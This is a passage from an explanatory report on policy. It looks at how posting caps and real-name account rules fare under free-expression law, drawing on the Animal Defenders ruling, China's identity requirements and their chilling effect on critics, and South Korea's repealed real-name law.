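The European Court accepted a stricter rule in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), when it voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The government had argued that rich groups could otherwise buy too much influence through powerful media. The majority gave weight to the animal rights group's ability to campaign through newspapers, social media and other channels. A cap on social media posts would restrict one of those alternatives.

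Under this test too, a limit of several hundred posts a day would be much easier to defend than a very low one. As in the United States, a government would also have to show that the limit worked and that less restrictive measures were not enough.

### Accounts tied to real names

The most direct way to stop people from using extra accounts to get around a cap is to record who owns each account. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires platforms to obtain users' real identities before letting them publish, and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide one. Earlier rules already applied this requirement to microblogs. Most people comply by linking their account to a phone number, which they can get only by showing identification.

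Users can still appear under a nickname, but the platform knows who they are and the authorities can find out. This makes a per-identity cap technically simple, although someone with several phone numbers may still have several accounts. Registration has not ended paid commenting, and Chinese police still prosecute the businesses behind it. These businesses can pay real people to post, or buy accounts that real people have registered.

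Real-name registration greatly reduces anonymity, which particularly harms people who criticise officials. King-wa Fu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong studied popular microbloggers in China around the time registration began in 2012. They concluded that the policy might have stopped some of the microbloggers from writing about social and political subjects. This effect is hard to separate from that of China's censorship, but the two reinforce each other, because registration lets the authorities identify whom to punish for a post that censors remove.

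In 2023, major Chinese platforms went further and began to require some commentators with at least 500,000 followers to show their real names publicly. A voluntary national online identity service introduced in July 2025 moves partly in the other direction. Users prove their identity to the state and receive a code that they can give to platforms instead of their name. The code keeps personal details from companies but, unlike a personhood credential, not from the government.

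In 2007, South Korea, a democracy, introduced real-name rules that required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments, mainly to reduce abuse. The telecommunications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13% of the total in the following year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular South Korean sites.

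The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement in August 2012. It found no meaningful reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites the rule didn't cover. People who feared retaliation could no longer speak anonymously, while anyone determined to post abuse could still do so on those sites.
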